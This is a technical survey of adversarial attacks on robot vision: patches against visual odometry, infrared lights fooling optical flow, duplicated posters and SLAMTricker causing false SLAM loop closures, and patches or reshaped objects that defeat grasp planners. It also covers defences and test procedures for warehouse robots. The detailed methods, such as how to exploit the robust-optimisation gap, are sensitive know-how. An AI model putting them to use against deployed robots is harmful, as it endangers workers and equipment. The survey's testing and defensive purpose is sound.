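Some newer systems don't match individual features. TartanVO, for example, is a neural network that estimates the camera's movement between two successive pictures. Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, designed patches against it using projected gradient descent, a method attackers also use against recognition. They searched for the patch that maximised the total position error over the points of a route.

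The researchers tested the patches in a simulated city, where each one hung on a building like a large billboard. They also used recordings from a small real drone, inserting the patch into the images afterwards. The errors below are percentages of the distance travelled.

| Test | Share of picture | Error without the attack | Error with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, patch designed for that route | 22% | 26% | 103% |
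| Simulation, new routes | 22% | 26% | 61% |
| Simulation, new routes, smaller patch | 10% | 26% | 48% |
| Simulation, new routes, smallest patch | 7.5% | 26% | 31% |
| Real recordings, new flights | 9% | 15% | 19% |
| Simulation, closed loop | Not stated | 63% | 71% |

Random patterns of the same size slightly reduced the error, so the billboard's design caused the increase, not its presence. The researchers gave the network the true length of each movement, so it could only get the direction wrong. On a straight route, an error of 61% corresponds to heading about 36 degrees off course throughout, and an error of 26% to about 15 degrees.

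The closed-loop result is much weaker. The error with the patch was only 1.12 times the error without it, mainly because the network was already far off after 45 metres even without the patch. These ten simulated flights are evidence that the patch can still have an effect when the robot's movements depend on its estimates, but they don't show that it would make a good navigation system dangerous.

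Other networks estimate optical flow, which is the movement of every pixel between two pictures. A robot can use it to notice moving objects or to estimate its own motion. Optical flow rests on the assumption that a point keeps its brightness as it moves. In one dimension,

s × u + b = 0

where s is the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, u is the movement in pixels and b is the change in brightness at a fixed pixel between the two pictures. If s is 10 and the surface moves 2 pixels, b is −20. A light that adds 20 to the second picture makes b zero, so the calculated movement is zero as well.

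*Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used this weakness to hide a moving plate from two networks, RAFT and PWC-Net. The plate carried infrared lights whose brightness changed from picture to picture, and it moved along a track 30 to 120 centimetres from the camera. The researchers scored each flow picture from 0 to 1, where 1 means no movement. In a typical RAFT setting, the attack raised the score from 0.82 to 0.92, removing more than half of the visible movement.

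The attack scored lower when the plate moved faster, but You and colleagues don't report scores without the attack at each speed, so part of the difference may be because slow objects are harder to see anyway. The lights also have to change in time with the camera. The test concerns an object's motion, and the researchers didn't try to fake the camera's motion or use a robot. In a warehouse, the closest equivalent danger is a robot that fails to notice a moving cart.

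### Classical and learned features

A third kind of system uses a neural network only to find and describe features and leaves the rest to a conventional program. GCN-SLAM combines the GCNv2 network with the later stages of ORB-SLAM2. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked GCN-SLAM without access to GCNv2. They used the fast gradient sign method to design noise against a network that classifies photographs, then added the noise to recorded indoor pictures.

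The table gives the share of pictures for which GCN-SLAM couldn't calculate a position, at different limits ε on the change to each pixel value.

| Recording | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning in a room | 0% | 76% | 76% | 77% |
| Moving around a room | 0% | 0% | 39% | 39% |
| Mostly floor | 14% | 15% | 27% | 45% |
| Desk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Desk, faster camera | 0.2% | 0% | 0.6% | 96% |

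The widely quoted figure of 76% therefore comes from one of five recordings, and the desk recording never lost track. It contains many objects and little camera movement, so matching is easy. The results also varied erratically with noise strength. When Gkeka and colleagues added noise only around detected objects, tracking failed on 92% of the pictures in the faster desk recording at ε = 0.005 and on none at ten times that strength. A tester should run each setting several times before drawing conclusions.

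Adding noise to the depth images made GCN-SLAM fail on every image. The program uses depth to place each feature in space, so even correctly matched features became useless. As with the attack on the colour images, the attacker needs access to the data.

Gkeka and colleagues suggest that the noise works by moving features to different places in each successive picture. Random noise could do the same, but they don't report testing any of equal strength. They also didn't run the recordings through ordinary ORB-SLAM2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 is about 13 of 255 brightness levels, so the noise can change the difference between two neighbouring pixels by up to 26 levels. ORB-SLAM2 normally accepts a corner at a difference of 20 levels, and at 7 where it finds too few corners, so this noise might well disturb it too.

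The test therefore doesn't prove that learned features are weaker than classical ones, though there is reason to expect their weaknesses to differ. FAST uses a fixed rule with a threshold, so a change of one or two brightness levels can't create a corner on a blank wall. But the rule is public, so an attacker can print details that satisfy it. A network can learn to find the same point again in different light or from a new angle, but an attacker can use its gradient to search for faint changes that mislead it.

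Learned features can also fail on a real robot. *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (2026) describes robots that located themselves by comparing live pictures with 500 stored ones. The researchers again altered the data rather than the scene, feeding altered data into the software once a second while the camera took ten pictures a second. Position errors increased on six routes.

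A fair comparison would run both kinds of feature finder on the same attacked recordings, with the same later stages and a random-noise control. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) offers a framework that already compares seven SLAM programs under fog and rain, and users can add other kinds of image damage.

A tester can start checking a robot already in service by parking it in front of a screen showing a moving picture. The wheels are still, so any movement the software calculates is false. The tester can then drive the robot past a poster full of repeated detail and past a plain poster of the same size. In both tests, the log should include the share of features that lie on the screen or poster, the share that outlier rejection discards, and every loss of tracking. It is safer for a robot to lose track and stop than to continue with high confidence in a wrong position.

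## False places: attacks on maps and loop closure

Attacks on position tracking usually build up an error gradually. Loop closure is meant to remove such errors, and Olson (2009) points out in *Recognizing places using spectrally clustered local matches* that the uncertainty in a robot's position would otherwise grow without limit. But if an attacker makes two distant places look alike, the software may join them in the map, and the robot's calculated position can suddenly jump by 100 metres.

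### How a robot recognises a place

The software first searches for candidate matches and then checks them. *ROVER* (2025) calls these stages retrieval and verification. In retrieval, the software reduces each picture to a short summary and compares it with the summaries of earlier pictures. ORB-SLAM2 makes this summary by sorting the features in a picture into types, called visual words, and counting how often each type occurs, regardless of its position. Newer systems use a neural network to turn the whole picture into a list of numbers.

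Verification checks how the features are arranged. The software matches individual features between the new picture and each candidate, much as it does in motion tracking, and looks for one camera movement that explains the matches. If enough matches fit that movement, the software accepts the loop closure and adjusts the whole map so that the two places coincide. Yu, Ye and colleagues write in *GV-Bench* that this check is necessary because a single false closure can be fatal.

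Both stages can fail without an attack. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) describes two recordings of the same indoor route, both made under cloudy skies but with the window blinds in different positions. On one stretch, the nine stored pictures that looked most similar all came from the wrong place. Stricter checks would prevent some false closures but would also reject true ones. *Why ORB-SLAM is missing commonly occurring loop closures?* reports that ORB-SLAM already misses a large fraction of the true closures in two public datasets.

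### Why two identical posters pass the check

Suppose the same poster hangs at both ends of a 100-metre corridor. A robot photographs the first poster from 2 metres away, drives down the corridor and photographs the second from the same distance. The features on the two posters match, and a single camera position, 2 metres in front of the first poster, explains all the matches. The geometric check correctly confirms that both pictures show the same pattern from a consistent viewpoint, but it can't rule out a second copy of that pattern elsewhere in the building.

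The walls around the poster may look different, but the software discards features that don't match as outliers. An attacker normally has to control most of the tracked features to fake motion, but a loop closure usually requires only a minimum number of consistent matches, so a poster can fake one even if most of the picture doesn't match. ORB-SLAM also requires similar matches in several successive pictures, but a poster stays in view long enough to provide them.

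*Perceptual Aliasing++* (Ikram, Khaliq and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated such an attack. Perceptual aliasing occurs when different places look alike in images. The attack used a simple, finely textured patch, needed no knowledge of the software's internals and worked both in edited images and in a real scene, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (Malone, Claxton and colleagues, 2025). The false loop closures distorted ORB-SLAM's map so badly that navigation failed. *Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the patch passed all of ORB-SLAM's geometric checks indoors.

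Ikram and colleagues proposed giving robots a database of attacked images so that they could reject loop closures based on similar images. This protects a robot only from patches that resemble the samples, and an attacker can print a patch with a new texture in minutes.

An attacker can cause a false loop closure even between two places that don't originally look alike. In their 2022 survey of false sensor signals, Xu, Han and colleagues made ORB-SLAM2 confuse a T-junction with a straight road. Working in simulation with recordings of a mid-size city, they copied some objects from the straight road to the junction and added patches to both. They chose small items with many corners and kept their relative sizes and positions the same in both scenes. This produced 34 pairs of matched features, enough for ORB-SLAM2 to accept a loop closure. When the simulated car reached the junction, the software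 moved the car's estimated position to the straight road.

The researchers tested a single example, gave no success rate, and acknowledged that physical experiments would be more convincing. Largely the same team later judged such conspicuous patches impractical in the real world. That objection is weaker in a warehouse, where two identical safety posters would not look unusual.

In *Attacking the Loop*, Kim, Urschler and colleagues (2023) target a different kind of system, which describes each place as a graph of features and objects and recognises it by comparing graphs. Small changes to the graph can make the comparison give the wrong result. An attacker needs access to the robot's data to change the graph directly, but only needs access to the aisle to hang a poster.

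### How one false closure shrinks a map

Most SLAM programs store the route as a pose graph, a chain of positions linked by measurements. Some links join successive positions and record how far the robot moved. Others are loop closures, which join positions from different times. The measurements never agree perfectly, so the software looks for the positions with the smallest total squared error.

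Suppose a robot drives down a straight corridor in ten steps and measures each step as 10 metres. A false loop closure then reports that the end of the corridor is the same place as the start. If d_i is the corrected length of step i and all the measurements have equal weight, the software has to

minimise (d_1 − 10)² + … + (d_10 − 10)² + (d_1 + … + d_10)²

The last term is the squared error of the false closure, which claims that the total distance is zero. Nothing distinguishes one step from another, so all ten get the same length d, and the total becomes 10(d − 10)² + (10d)². Setting its slope to zero gives

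20(d − 10) + 200d = 0, and so d = 10/11 ≈ 0.91

Each step shrinks from 10 metres to 0.91 metres, and the 100-metre corridor becomes 9.1 metres long. One false measurement can distort ten correct ones this much because the errors are squared before they are added. Keeping the corridor at its true length would give the false closure an error of 100 metres, which would add 10,000 to the total. Shrinking the steps spreads the error over all eleven measurements, and their errors of 9.1 metres each add only 909.

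Real programs weight each measurement by its expected precision. If the closure has w times the weight of a step, the corridor's length becomes 100/(1 + 10w) metres. A closure with a tenth of the weight of a step still halves the corridor, and one with a hundredth shortens it to 91 metres. On a real floor plan, the software can also bend the route, because ten equal steps with 36-degree turns between them lead back to the start. *AEROS* (Ramezani, Mattamala and Fallon, 2021) describes the usual result as a twisted route and a corrupted map, which then affects path planning and collision avoidance.

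### Rejecting one false closure, and several that agree

Robust optimisation limits how much a single measurement can add to the total. Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*, use truncated least squares, in which a loop closure with error r adds

r² if r is at most c, and c² otherwise

With c = 10 metres, the false closure in the corridor can add at most 100 to the total. Leaving the map alone now gives a total of 100 and shrinking it gives 909, so the software ignores the closure and the corridor stays 100 metres long. The software would still use a true closure. If the robot had returned to its start after ten steps and its measurements left a gap of 5 metres, correcting them would give a total of only 25/11, or about 2.3.

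A less drastic formula, the Huber loss, keeps growing beyond the limit, but in proportion to the error instead of its square. This makes the calculation easier, but the false closure still influences the map. With a limit of 1 metre, it still shortens the corridor to 90 metres. Another common method, switchable constraints, gives each closure a weight, called a switch, that the software can lower, but adds a penalty for doing so. Without the penalty, the software would switch off every closure, including the true ones.

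Truncation also has a gap that an attacker can use. If a closure disagrees with n steps by D metres in total, accepting it costs D²/(n + 1). The software therefore accepts any false closure for which

D < c × √(n + 1)

With c = 10, this is 33 metres after 10 steps and 100 metres after 100 steps. The longer the robot has driven since its last true closure, the larger the false correction it will accept. A smaller c narrows the gap but makes the software reject more true closures.

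Several false closures that agree are much harder to reject. Suppose the robot takes ten pictures of the second poster, and each produces a closure to the start of the corridor. Rejecting all ten has a cost of 10 × 100 = 1,000. Accepting them has a cost of only 990, because shrinking the corridor once satisfies them all. The software therefore accepts them, and the corridor on the map becomes 1 metre long. If the ten closures had pointed to ten widely separated places, each 100 metres from the robot's true position, the software could have satisfied only one at a time. Accepting one and rejecting the other nine would have had a cost of 909 + 900 = 1,809, so the software would have rejected all ten.

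An attacker gets this agreement without extra effort. Lajoie and colleagues explain that perceptual aliasing naturally produces many consistent errors, because a robot takes its pictures in succession. Their method links the decisions about neighbouring closures, so rejecting one makes the software more likely to reject the others. It produced correct maps even when half the closures were false and closely related, but their implementation was slow. *GraphTinker* reports that existing methods tend to fail when most closures are false, and proposes filtering the closures before the optimisation starts.

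Lajoie et al. and Ramezani et al. both assume that the step measurements are reliable and only the closures can be false. An attacker can break that assumption by also falsifying the camera's motion estimate, for example with the sliding projection used in Phantom Path. This is another reason to measure movement with the wheels as well as the camera. *ROVER* uses the route in a similar way, but earlier in the process. It checks each proposed closure against the robot's trajectory because geometry alone can't separate true closures from false ones in repetitive surroundings.

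### SLAMTricker: choosing the weakest point on the route

Xu, Deng and colleagues built SLAMTricker, a program that looks for the places on a route where the fewest objects would do the most damage. The attacker first films the route with a camera similar to the robot's. SLAMTricker then works out which points the robot's software would store in its map. It searches for pictures in which many of these points lie close together, because one well-placed object can cover or imitate a whole cluster. The attacker needs to know which SLAM program the robot uses, but doesn't need the program's settings or the robot's own pictures.

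The researchers describe four attacks and tried each on public recordings and with a ground robot.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example on a recording | Trial with the ground robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose deviation | Moves features slowly in one direction | A truck with patches creeps past a car waiting at a junction; the calculated route veers off | A projected tree slides along a wall; the robot hits a wall while correcting a shift that never happened |
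| Relocalization | Covers features until too few matches remain | One object cuts the usable matches from 16 to 9, and tracking fails | A second robot carrying white paper drives in front; the victim needs about 12 seconds to find its position again |
| Map point manipulation | Hides stable points or adds false ones | A white van reduces the map points in one picture from 56 to 21 | A traffic cone and a patterned whiteboard appear before the robot's second visit; it fails to recognise the place |
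| Illusion creation | Puts the same pattern in two places | Trucks with patches stand at two places; the car's position jumps from one to the other | Patterned whiteboards stand in two similar parts of an outdoor corridor; the robot closes a false loop and draws a wrong map |

The third attack works because ORB-SLAM deletes a new map point unless it keeps detecting the point in later pictures. In the van example, 20 of the 56 points lay in dense clusters that two objects could have covered. The van was larger than necessary and removed 35 points. In the robot trial, the same attack added points instead of removing them and prevented a true loop closure, so the robot did not get the correction it needed.

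Pose deviation works best on a vehicle that is standing still. ORB-SLAM rechecks its recent positions against the map when the view has changed enough, and a waiting vehicle's view hardly changes. During a red light of 60 to 90 seconds, a camera that takes ten pictures a second records 600 to 900 pictures, over which a false shift can build up. A warehouse robot waiting at a charging point or a blocked crossing would be similarly vulnerable.

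The tests on recordings covered three SLAM programs (ORB-SLAM2, ORB-SLAM3 and DynaSLAM) and four datasets. KITTI and 4Seasons contain road scenes, EuRoC drone flights in a machine hall, and TUM indoor scenes. The researchers ran each attack 20 times on each dataset. They plotted the success rates but didn't give the exact values, and even an attack that succeeded in all 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%.

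Relocalization was easy to trigger in the EuRoC dataset because the hall was dark and most map points lay on its bright windows. Illusion creation was difficult in EuRoC and TUM because a single hall contains few places that resemble each other. A warehouse with 40 identical aisles has many such places, so illusion creation should be easier there. Map point manipulation succeeded often on all four datasets.

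For the physical trials, Xu, Deng and colleagues put a GoPro camera on a small wheeled robot running ORB-SLAM3. They repeated each attack 20 times while varying the resolution, the speed, the route and whether a person walked through the scene. The attacks still worked with the person present and on slightly different routes. The researchers simulated higher speeds by dropping frames from recorded video, so these runs don't show how a faster robot would have steered. The relocalization attack succeeded more often with fewer map points, for example at low resolution. The paper contradicts itself on illusion creation, saying that a false closure needs many matching points but reporting that the attack succeeded less often as their number rose. A tester should try this attack at several resolutions.

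The main limit is that the attacker has to predict the robot's route. If the robot takes a different aisle or approaches from another angle, the chosen objects may no longer cover the right points. This protects a robot vacuum cleaner better than a warehouse robot, which may drive the same route hundreds of times a day. The attack is also unsuitable for scenes with features scattered all over the picture, because the attacker would need too many objects. Xu, Deng and colleagues did not test the attack in strong sunlight, rain or crowds, or on SLAM programs that use whole images or neural networks instead of separate features. They present control over the false position as the main advance on earlier attacks, but don't report how close the robot's false positions came to the intended ones.

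They suggest choosing randomly among the good matches, so that an attacker can't predict which ones the software will use. This defence makes tracking less accurate if it accepts second-best matches, and makes it more likely that too few matches remain if it leaves some out.

### Attacks on place recognition

Some robots locate themselves by retrieval alone, which means finding the stored picture that looks most like the current one and using that picture's position as their own. Malone and colleagues tested three such systems, AP-GeM, NetVLAD and SALAD, on recordings from an office and a university campus. They altered the list of numbers each network produces from a picture, so their results apply to an attacker with access to the software and don't show what an attacker could do with a poster.

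They replaced part of each list with a constant, with random values, with values from an earlier picture, or with values copied from a stored picture of another place. The copied values did by far the most damage. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the list for the current picture almost equals the stored list for the right place, and D² is the squared distance between that list and the one for a wrong place. If the attacker copies a share p of the values from the wrong place, the squared distances become roughly

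p × D² to the right place, and (1 − p) × D² to the wrong one

The wrong place becomes the better match once p exceeds one half. Random values move the list away from all stored places by similar amounts, so the right place usually stays closest. In the tests, errors rose sharply once the attack changed 40% to 50% of the values. Copied values did more damage in the office than on the campus, probably because the office corridors already looked alike.

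Malone and colleagues then examined how much a detector would help. They divided each route into zones and gave the simulated robot two speeds. In each zone, every picture had a 10% chance of being attacked at one speed and a 70% chance at the other, and the robot didn't know which speed was safer. After ten alarms, it tried both speeds for ten pictures each and kept the one with fewer alarms. Speed stands for anything a robot could change in response, such as its route or its sensors. The detectors were also simulated, and raised alarms at random at rates the researchers had chosen. The table shows the average position error over 100 runs per recording.

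| System and recording | No detector | Detects 75% of attacks, 25% false alarms | Detects 95% of attacks, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-GeM, office | 0.83 m | 0.42 m | 0.30 m |
| NetVLAD, office | 1.35 m | 0.69 m | 0.49 m |
| SALAD, office | 0.60 m | 0.25 m | 0.16 m |
| AP-GeM, campus | 1.03 m | 0.49 m | 0.35 m |
| NetVLAD, campus | 1.44 m | 0.57 m | 0.35 m |
| SALAD, campus | 0.65 m | 0.38 m | 0.29 m |

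The weaker detector cut the average error by 42% to 60%. A detector that was no better than chance gave no clear improvement. The median error was at most 20 centimetres with or without a detector, and the largest errors stayed at about 35 metres in the office and 81 metres on the campus. The weaker detector therefore made large errors rarer but did not reduce the worst ones, so a robot that acts on every position estimate could still drive into a rack.

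The false alarms would also matter much more in ordinary use. In this experiment, a robot that kept to one speed met an attack in about 40% of its pictures, and at that rate two out of three alarms from the weaker detector would be genuine. If an attack affected one picture in 1,000, only about one alarm in 330 would be genuine, and the robot would raise a false alarm on about one picture in four. A real detector might not perform even this well.

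In another test, Malone and colleagues made faint changes to 3,876 pictures of city streets, using the fast gradient sign method to design the changes against a fourth network, MixVPR. The share of pictures that MixVPR placed within 3 metres of the right position fell from 86% to 25%. The same altered pictures lowered NetVLAD's share from 68% to 46%, SALAD's from 85% to 68% and AP-GeM's from 71% to 60%. An attacker who doesn't know which network a robot uses can therefore still do some damage, but much less than one who does.

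### Looking for false closures in a warehouse

A tester should first drive the robot without an attack, because identical racks alone can cause false closures. For each closure, the log should record the number of matched features, the part of the picture they cover, how far the closure disagrees with the distance measured by the wheels, and how many neighbouring closures agree with it. The tester can then hang the same poster in two aisles and, as a control, repeat the drive with two different posters of the same size.

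A robot can reject large false loop closures by checking them against its wheel odometry. If the odometry error is normally 2% of the distance driven, the robot's estimated position is uncertain by about 2 metres after 100 metres, so a closure that moves the estimate by 50 metres is almost certainly false. A closure that moves it by 1.5 metres would pass this check, but that is roughly the distance between neighbouring shelf bays. The tester should therefore also hang identical posters in two adjacent bays and check which bay the robot reaches into.

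## Grasp planners that choose a grasp from an image

Once the warehouse robot has reached the right shelf bay, a grasp planner decides where it should put its fingers. The planner scores many possible grasps in a colour or depth image, and the arm carries out the one with the highest score. An attacker can therefore make the robot choose a bad grasp by raising its score above that of every good one, without hiding the box or changing its label.

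### From a picture to a closed gripper

Many planners assume a gripper with two parallel fingers that approaches from a fixed direction, usually from above. A grasp then consists of a position in the image, an angle, and a width, which is how far the fingers open before closing. *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017) describes a network that scores candidate grasps one at a time from a depth image, after training on 6.7 million examples made from 1,500 object models. *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping* (2018) describes GG-CNN, which processes the whole image at once and produces three maps, which give the quality, angle and width of a grasp centred at each pixel.

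*Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction* (Li, Beuran and Chong, 2025) explains how networks of this second type learn to score quality. In the training pictures, rectangles mark good grasps. Pixels in the middle third of a rectangle are labelled 1 and all others 0, and the network learns to predict these values. A score of 0.82 therefore means that a spot looks much like the middle of a good grasp in the training pictures, not that the robot has an 82% chance of lifting the box.

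The robot picks the pixel with the highest grasp quality, reads the grasp angle and width at that pixel, and converts the pixel into a point in space. The conversion reverses the projection rule from the stereo calculation. At a measured depth d, a pixel n pixels to the right of the image centre corresponds to a point n × d/f to the right of the camera's axis.

A rotation and a shift, known from calibration, convert this point into the arm's coordinates. The arm moves there, turns the gripper, opens it to the chosen width and closes it.

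Suppose a camera with a focal length of 640 pixels looks down at a box half a metre away. The best grasp on the box is 32 pixels to the right of the image centre and scores 0.82. A spot on the lid of the neighbouring carton, 160 pixels to the right of the centre, scores 0.30, so the robot ignores it. An attacker then sticks a patch on the lid that raises the spot's score to 0.90, and the robot chooses that spot instead. The target moves from 2.5 to 12.5 centimetres right of the camera's axis, so the gripper comes down 10 centimetres from the correct grasp. If the width map gives a gripper opening of 4 centimetres there and the carton is 30 centimetres wide, the fingers hit the lid.

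A minimum score wouldn't prevent this, because any threshold that accepts the true grasp at 0.82 also accepts the false one at 0.90. False depth causes a different error. If the pixel is right but the depth is 3 centimetres too large, the gripper's target will also be 3 centimetres too deep.

Li and colleagues designed patches to raise quality scores, although for a protective purpose. They pasted the patches into pictures of single objects and measured the share of patch pixels that scored above 0.5. This share was over 90% for four of the six networks, 71% for the fifth and 27% for the sixth. They designed each patch with full knowledge of the network and didn't print any, so the result supports the example above only for digital attacks.

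An attacker can also lower the score of a good grasp. Alharthi and Brandão did this in 2024 by changing the brightness of a single pixel, and also by placing a barely visible sphere in the scene, according to *AdvGrasp* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025). Wang, Han and colleagues argue, however, that a lower score doesn't necessarily make the grasp fail. They show a high-scoring grasp that failed and a low-scoring one that succeeded.

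### Is the picture wrong, or the object?

A robot can drop an ordinary box because a corrupted image made the planner misjudge it, as in the example above. It can also drop an object when the image is accurate, because the object's shape makes a promising grasp fail. Protecting the camera helps only when the failure comes from a corrupted image.

A tester can check whether the image caused a failed grasp by giving the planner a clean image or an accurate 3D model of the same object in the same position. If the planner now chooses a grasp that works, the original image caused the failure. If it chooses much the same grasp and the object still slips, the cause is the object, the gripper or the planner's criteria for a good grasp.

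*Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping* proposes two sets of objects suitable for testing grasp planners. The first contains eight 3D-printed shapes from the *Dex-Net 2.0* tests, with curved and sloping surfaces that are hard or impossible to grip. They are labelled "adversarial" only because of their awkward shapes. The second contains household objects, some of which are hard to see properly, such as a black clamp, a mug with thin reflective edges and a toothbrush in clear packaging.

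### Objects that slip out of a good-looking grasp

Two fingers hold an object by friction. If each finger presses with force F and the friction coefficient is μ, the fingers can carry a mass m only if

2 × μ × F ≥ m × g

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. With μ = 0.6, a 1 kg object needs at least 8.2 newtons (N) from each finger. It needs more if the fingers hold it away from its centre of mass, because its weight then twists it in the grip.

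Gripping a sloping surface also uses some of the available friction. If one finger presses straight onto a flat face and the opposite face slopes by 10 degrees, the object will slip unless μ is at least tan 10°, or about 0.18. A slope of 30 degrees requires a μ of about 0.58.

*Adversarial Grasp Objects* (Wang, Tseng and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways to use this weakness to design objects that resemble ordinary ones but are harder to grip. Two methods move the corners of opposing faces, one at random and the other systematically, and the third generates new shapes with a neural network. The table shows how much each method lowered "graspability", a calculated measure of how reliably a two-finger gripper can hold the object.

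| Object | Random changes | Systematic changes | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersecting cylinders | 32% | 32% | 22% |
| Intersecting prisms | 12% | 11% | 36% |
| Bottles | 32% | 21% | 17% |

The researchers then printed some of the objects. *Adversarial Objects Train Robots To Improve Ability To Grasp* (Low, 2019) reproduces a report by the journalist Evan Ackerman on early physical tests with altered cubes and cuboctahedrons, which have eight triangular and six square faces. The planning software predicted that every grasp would succeed, but only 13% did. Low doesn't give the number of attempts, which determines how precise that figure is. If 2 of 15 grasps succeeded, the true rate could be from about 2% to 40%, compared with about 7% to 21% if 13 of 100 succeeded.

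The altered cube had shallow pyramids on three of its faces, and the flattest had a slope of 10 degrees. On a 5-centimetre cube, that pyramid would be only 4.4 millimetres high. With the stereo camera from the earlier depth examples, half a metre away, this would change the shift between the two images by about half a pixel, so the robot could easily mistake the object for a plain cube.

Whether a grasp holds depends as much on the gripper as on the object's shape. The tests used fingers that touched the object at a single point, which do little to stop it twisting. Futurism's *Hot Potato* notes that most people can pick the objects up easily, but Low reports that people had trouble when they wore thimbles and used only two fingers. Soft, wide fingertips might well hold the flattest pyramid, so a tester should use the robot's own gripper rather than rely on the 13% figure.

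### AdvGrasp: less lift and less stability

*AdvGrasp* changes an object's shape to weaken a particular grasp. It minimises the grasp's lifting ability and stability together. Lifting ability is the object's weight divided by the finger force needed to hold it. Stability is the smallest combination of push and twist that the grasp can't resist. A third term in the calculation keeps the surface smooth, so the object still looks much the same.

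Wang, Han and colleagues tested 20 objects in simulation, with up to ten two-finger grasps and five three-finger grasps for each. They used only grasps that had lifted the original object, and counted a grasp as failed if the object slipped more than 2 centimetres or turned more than 10 degrees. These are the averages over all 20 objects:

| Measure | Two fingers: original | Two fingers: altered | Three fingers: original | Three fingers: altered |
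|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest force that lifts 1 kg | 19.8 N | 26.1 N | 11.8 N | 19.9 N |
| Largest mass lifted with 50 N per finger | 3.6 kg | 3.1 kg | 5.8 kg | 3.1 kg |
| Largest brief push withstood from any tested direction | 33 N | 22 N | 43 N | 27 N |

The attack didn't work on every object. With two fingers, six of the 20 needed less force after the change, including a toy aeroplane, for which the force fell from 29.2 N to 14.6 N. A stronger grip would also have overcome much of the effect. Going by the figures for each object, a two-finger gripper pressing with 30 N could lift 18 of the original objects but only 13 of the altered ones. At 50 N, it could lift all 20 in either form.

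For a physical test, the researchers printed two of the objects, a cosmetics container and a soup can, and weighted them with lead balls to 1 kg. The gripper pressed with 30 N on the container and 20 N on the can. It lifted both originals and dropped both altered versions. Each force was between the simulated averages for the original and the altered object, so the result fits the simulation. But the researchers don't report repeated trials, so the physical success rate is unknown.

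The grasp also stayed the same after the object changed. A robot that plans a new grasp for the altered object might choose a better one, but PointNetGPD, a network that evaluates grasps from the shape near the fingers, failed to classify many of the weakened grasps as bad.

An uneven load can cause similar failures by accident. If the fingers hold a 1 kg box 10 centimetres from its centre of mass, the weight twists it with about 1 newton metre, and a camera can't detect the uneven load through the cardboard. A tester can try an ordinary box with a weight at one end before printing any special shapes.

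Better planning can help with difficult shapes. *Adversarial Game-Theoretic Algorithm for Dexterous Grasp Synthesis* (2025) describes a planner for multi-fingered hands that works like a game in which one player chooses the grasp and the other looks for movements that would free the object. The planner succeeded in 76% of simulated tests and took about a second or less per grasp. But it relies on knowing the object's shape and position, so a corrupted image that gives it the wrong values could still mislead it.

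### Perturbations that protect hands

A planner that can grasp unfamiliar objects may also give a human hand a high grasp score. Even if it targets a box beside the hand, the gripper's fingers can hit the hand as they open. To reduce this danger, Li and colleagues used software that adds an adversarial perturbation to the camera image, so nobody has to wear or print a pattern.

The method relies on a side effect the same laboratory noticed earlier. When a high-scoring object comes within about a centimetre of a lower-scoring one, the second object's score falls. The software finds the hand in each picture, covers it with a pattern designed to score high, and uses projected gradient descent to adapt the pattern to the hand's shape. This lowers the scores of nearby objects. The software then sets the hand's own score to zero, and the robot chooses the best remaining grasp.

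In the robot tests, a motionless hand lay within half a centimetre of the highest-scoring object. The table shows how often the gripper hit the hand.

| Scene | Method | Grasps | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten objects | Ordinary planner | 100 | 62% |
| Ten objects | Hand's score set to zero | 100 | 58% |
| Ten objects | Adversarial pattern | 100 | 16% |
| Thirty objects, several hands | Zero score for the hand and a narrow border | 150 | 50.7% |
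| Thirty objects, several hands | Lower scores near the hand, rising with distance | 150 | 36.7% |
| Thirty objects, several hands | Adversarial pattern | 150 | 13.3% |

This is a large improvement in a deliberately difficult test, but a robot that hits a hand in one of every six or seven such grasps isn't safe. The effect also weakens quickly as the gap between the hand and the object grows. In 195 trials at each distance, the robot's best grasp avoided both 93% of the time when they touched, 81% at half a centimetre, 48% at 1 centimetre and 17% at 2 centimetres, which can easily be the thickness of a gripper finger.

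The comparison with simpler methods depends on the width of the zero-score border. Li and colleagues made it 10 pixels wide, because a wider border would have put more of the table out of the robot's reach. With the example camera at half a metre, 10 pixels cover only 8 millimetres. A border of 10 centimetres might prevent far more collisions, which seems worth losing access to part of the table for a few seconds. Five robotics researchers who tried the adversarial method rated its safety at 4.8 out of 5 on average, but such ratings are a poor substitute for counting collisions.

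### Why colour and depth need balancing

Li and colleagues changed only the colour image, but many planners also use depth. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the method to both in *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping*. They argue that grasp networks respond more strongly to depth, because a grasp depends on the object's shape. The software has time for only a few adjustments per image, so the depth pattern can produce most of the effect.

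To balance them, Xie and colleagues measure how strongly the hand's quality score responds to each kind of change. They divide the size of the colour gradient by three, because colour has three channels and depth has one, and then calculate

ρ = depth sensitivity / colour sensitivity per channel

The software multiplies the colour gradient by ρ. If the sensitivities are 0.6 for depth and 0.2 for colour, ρ is 3, and tripling the colour gradient makes the two equal. This helps only if the gradient's size affects the adjustment. The earlier method used only the gradient's sign, which doesn't change when multiplied by a positive number. Xie and colleagues don't say whether they also used only the sign.

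They also started the depth pattern from values around zero, to match how the software prepares depth images, and allowed it to change more at greater distances, where depth sensors are noisier. In separate tests on three networks, each of the three measures improved the pattern's scores on two networks and worsened them on the third, by at most 3.3 percentage points either way. These results therefore support balancing less strongly than the theory does.

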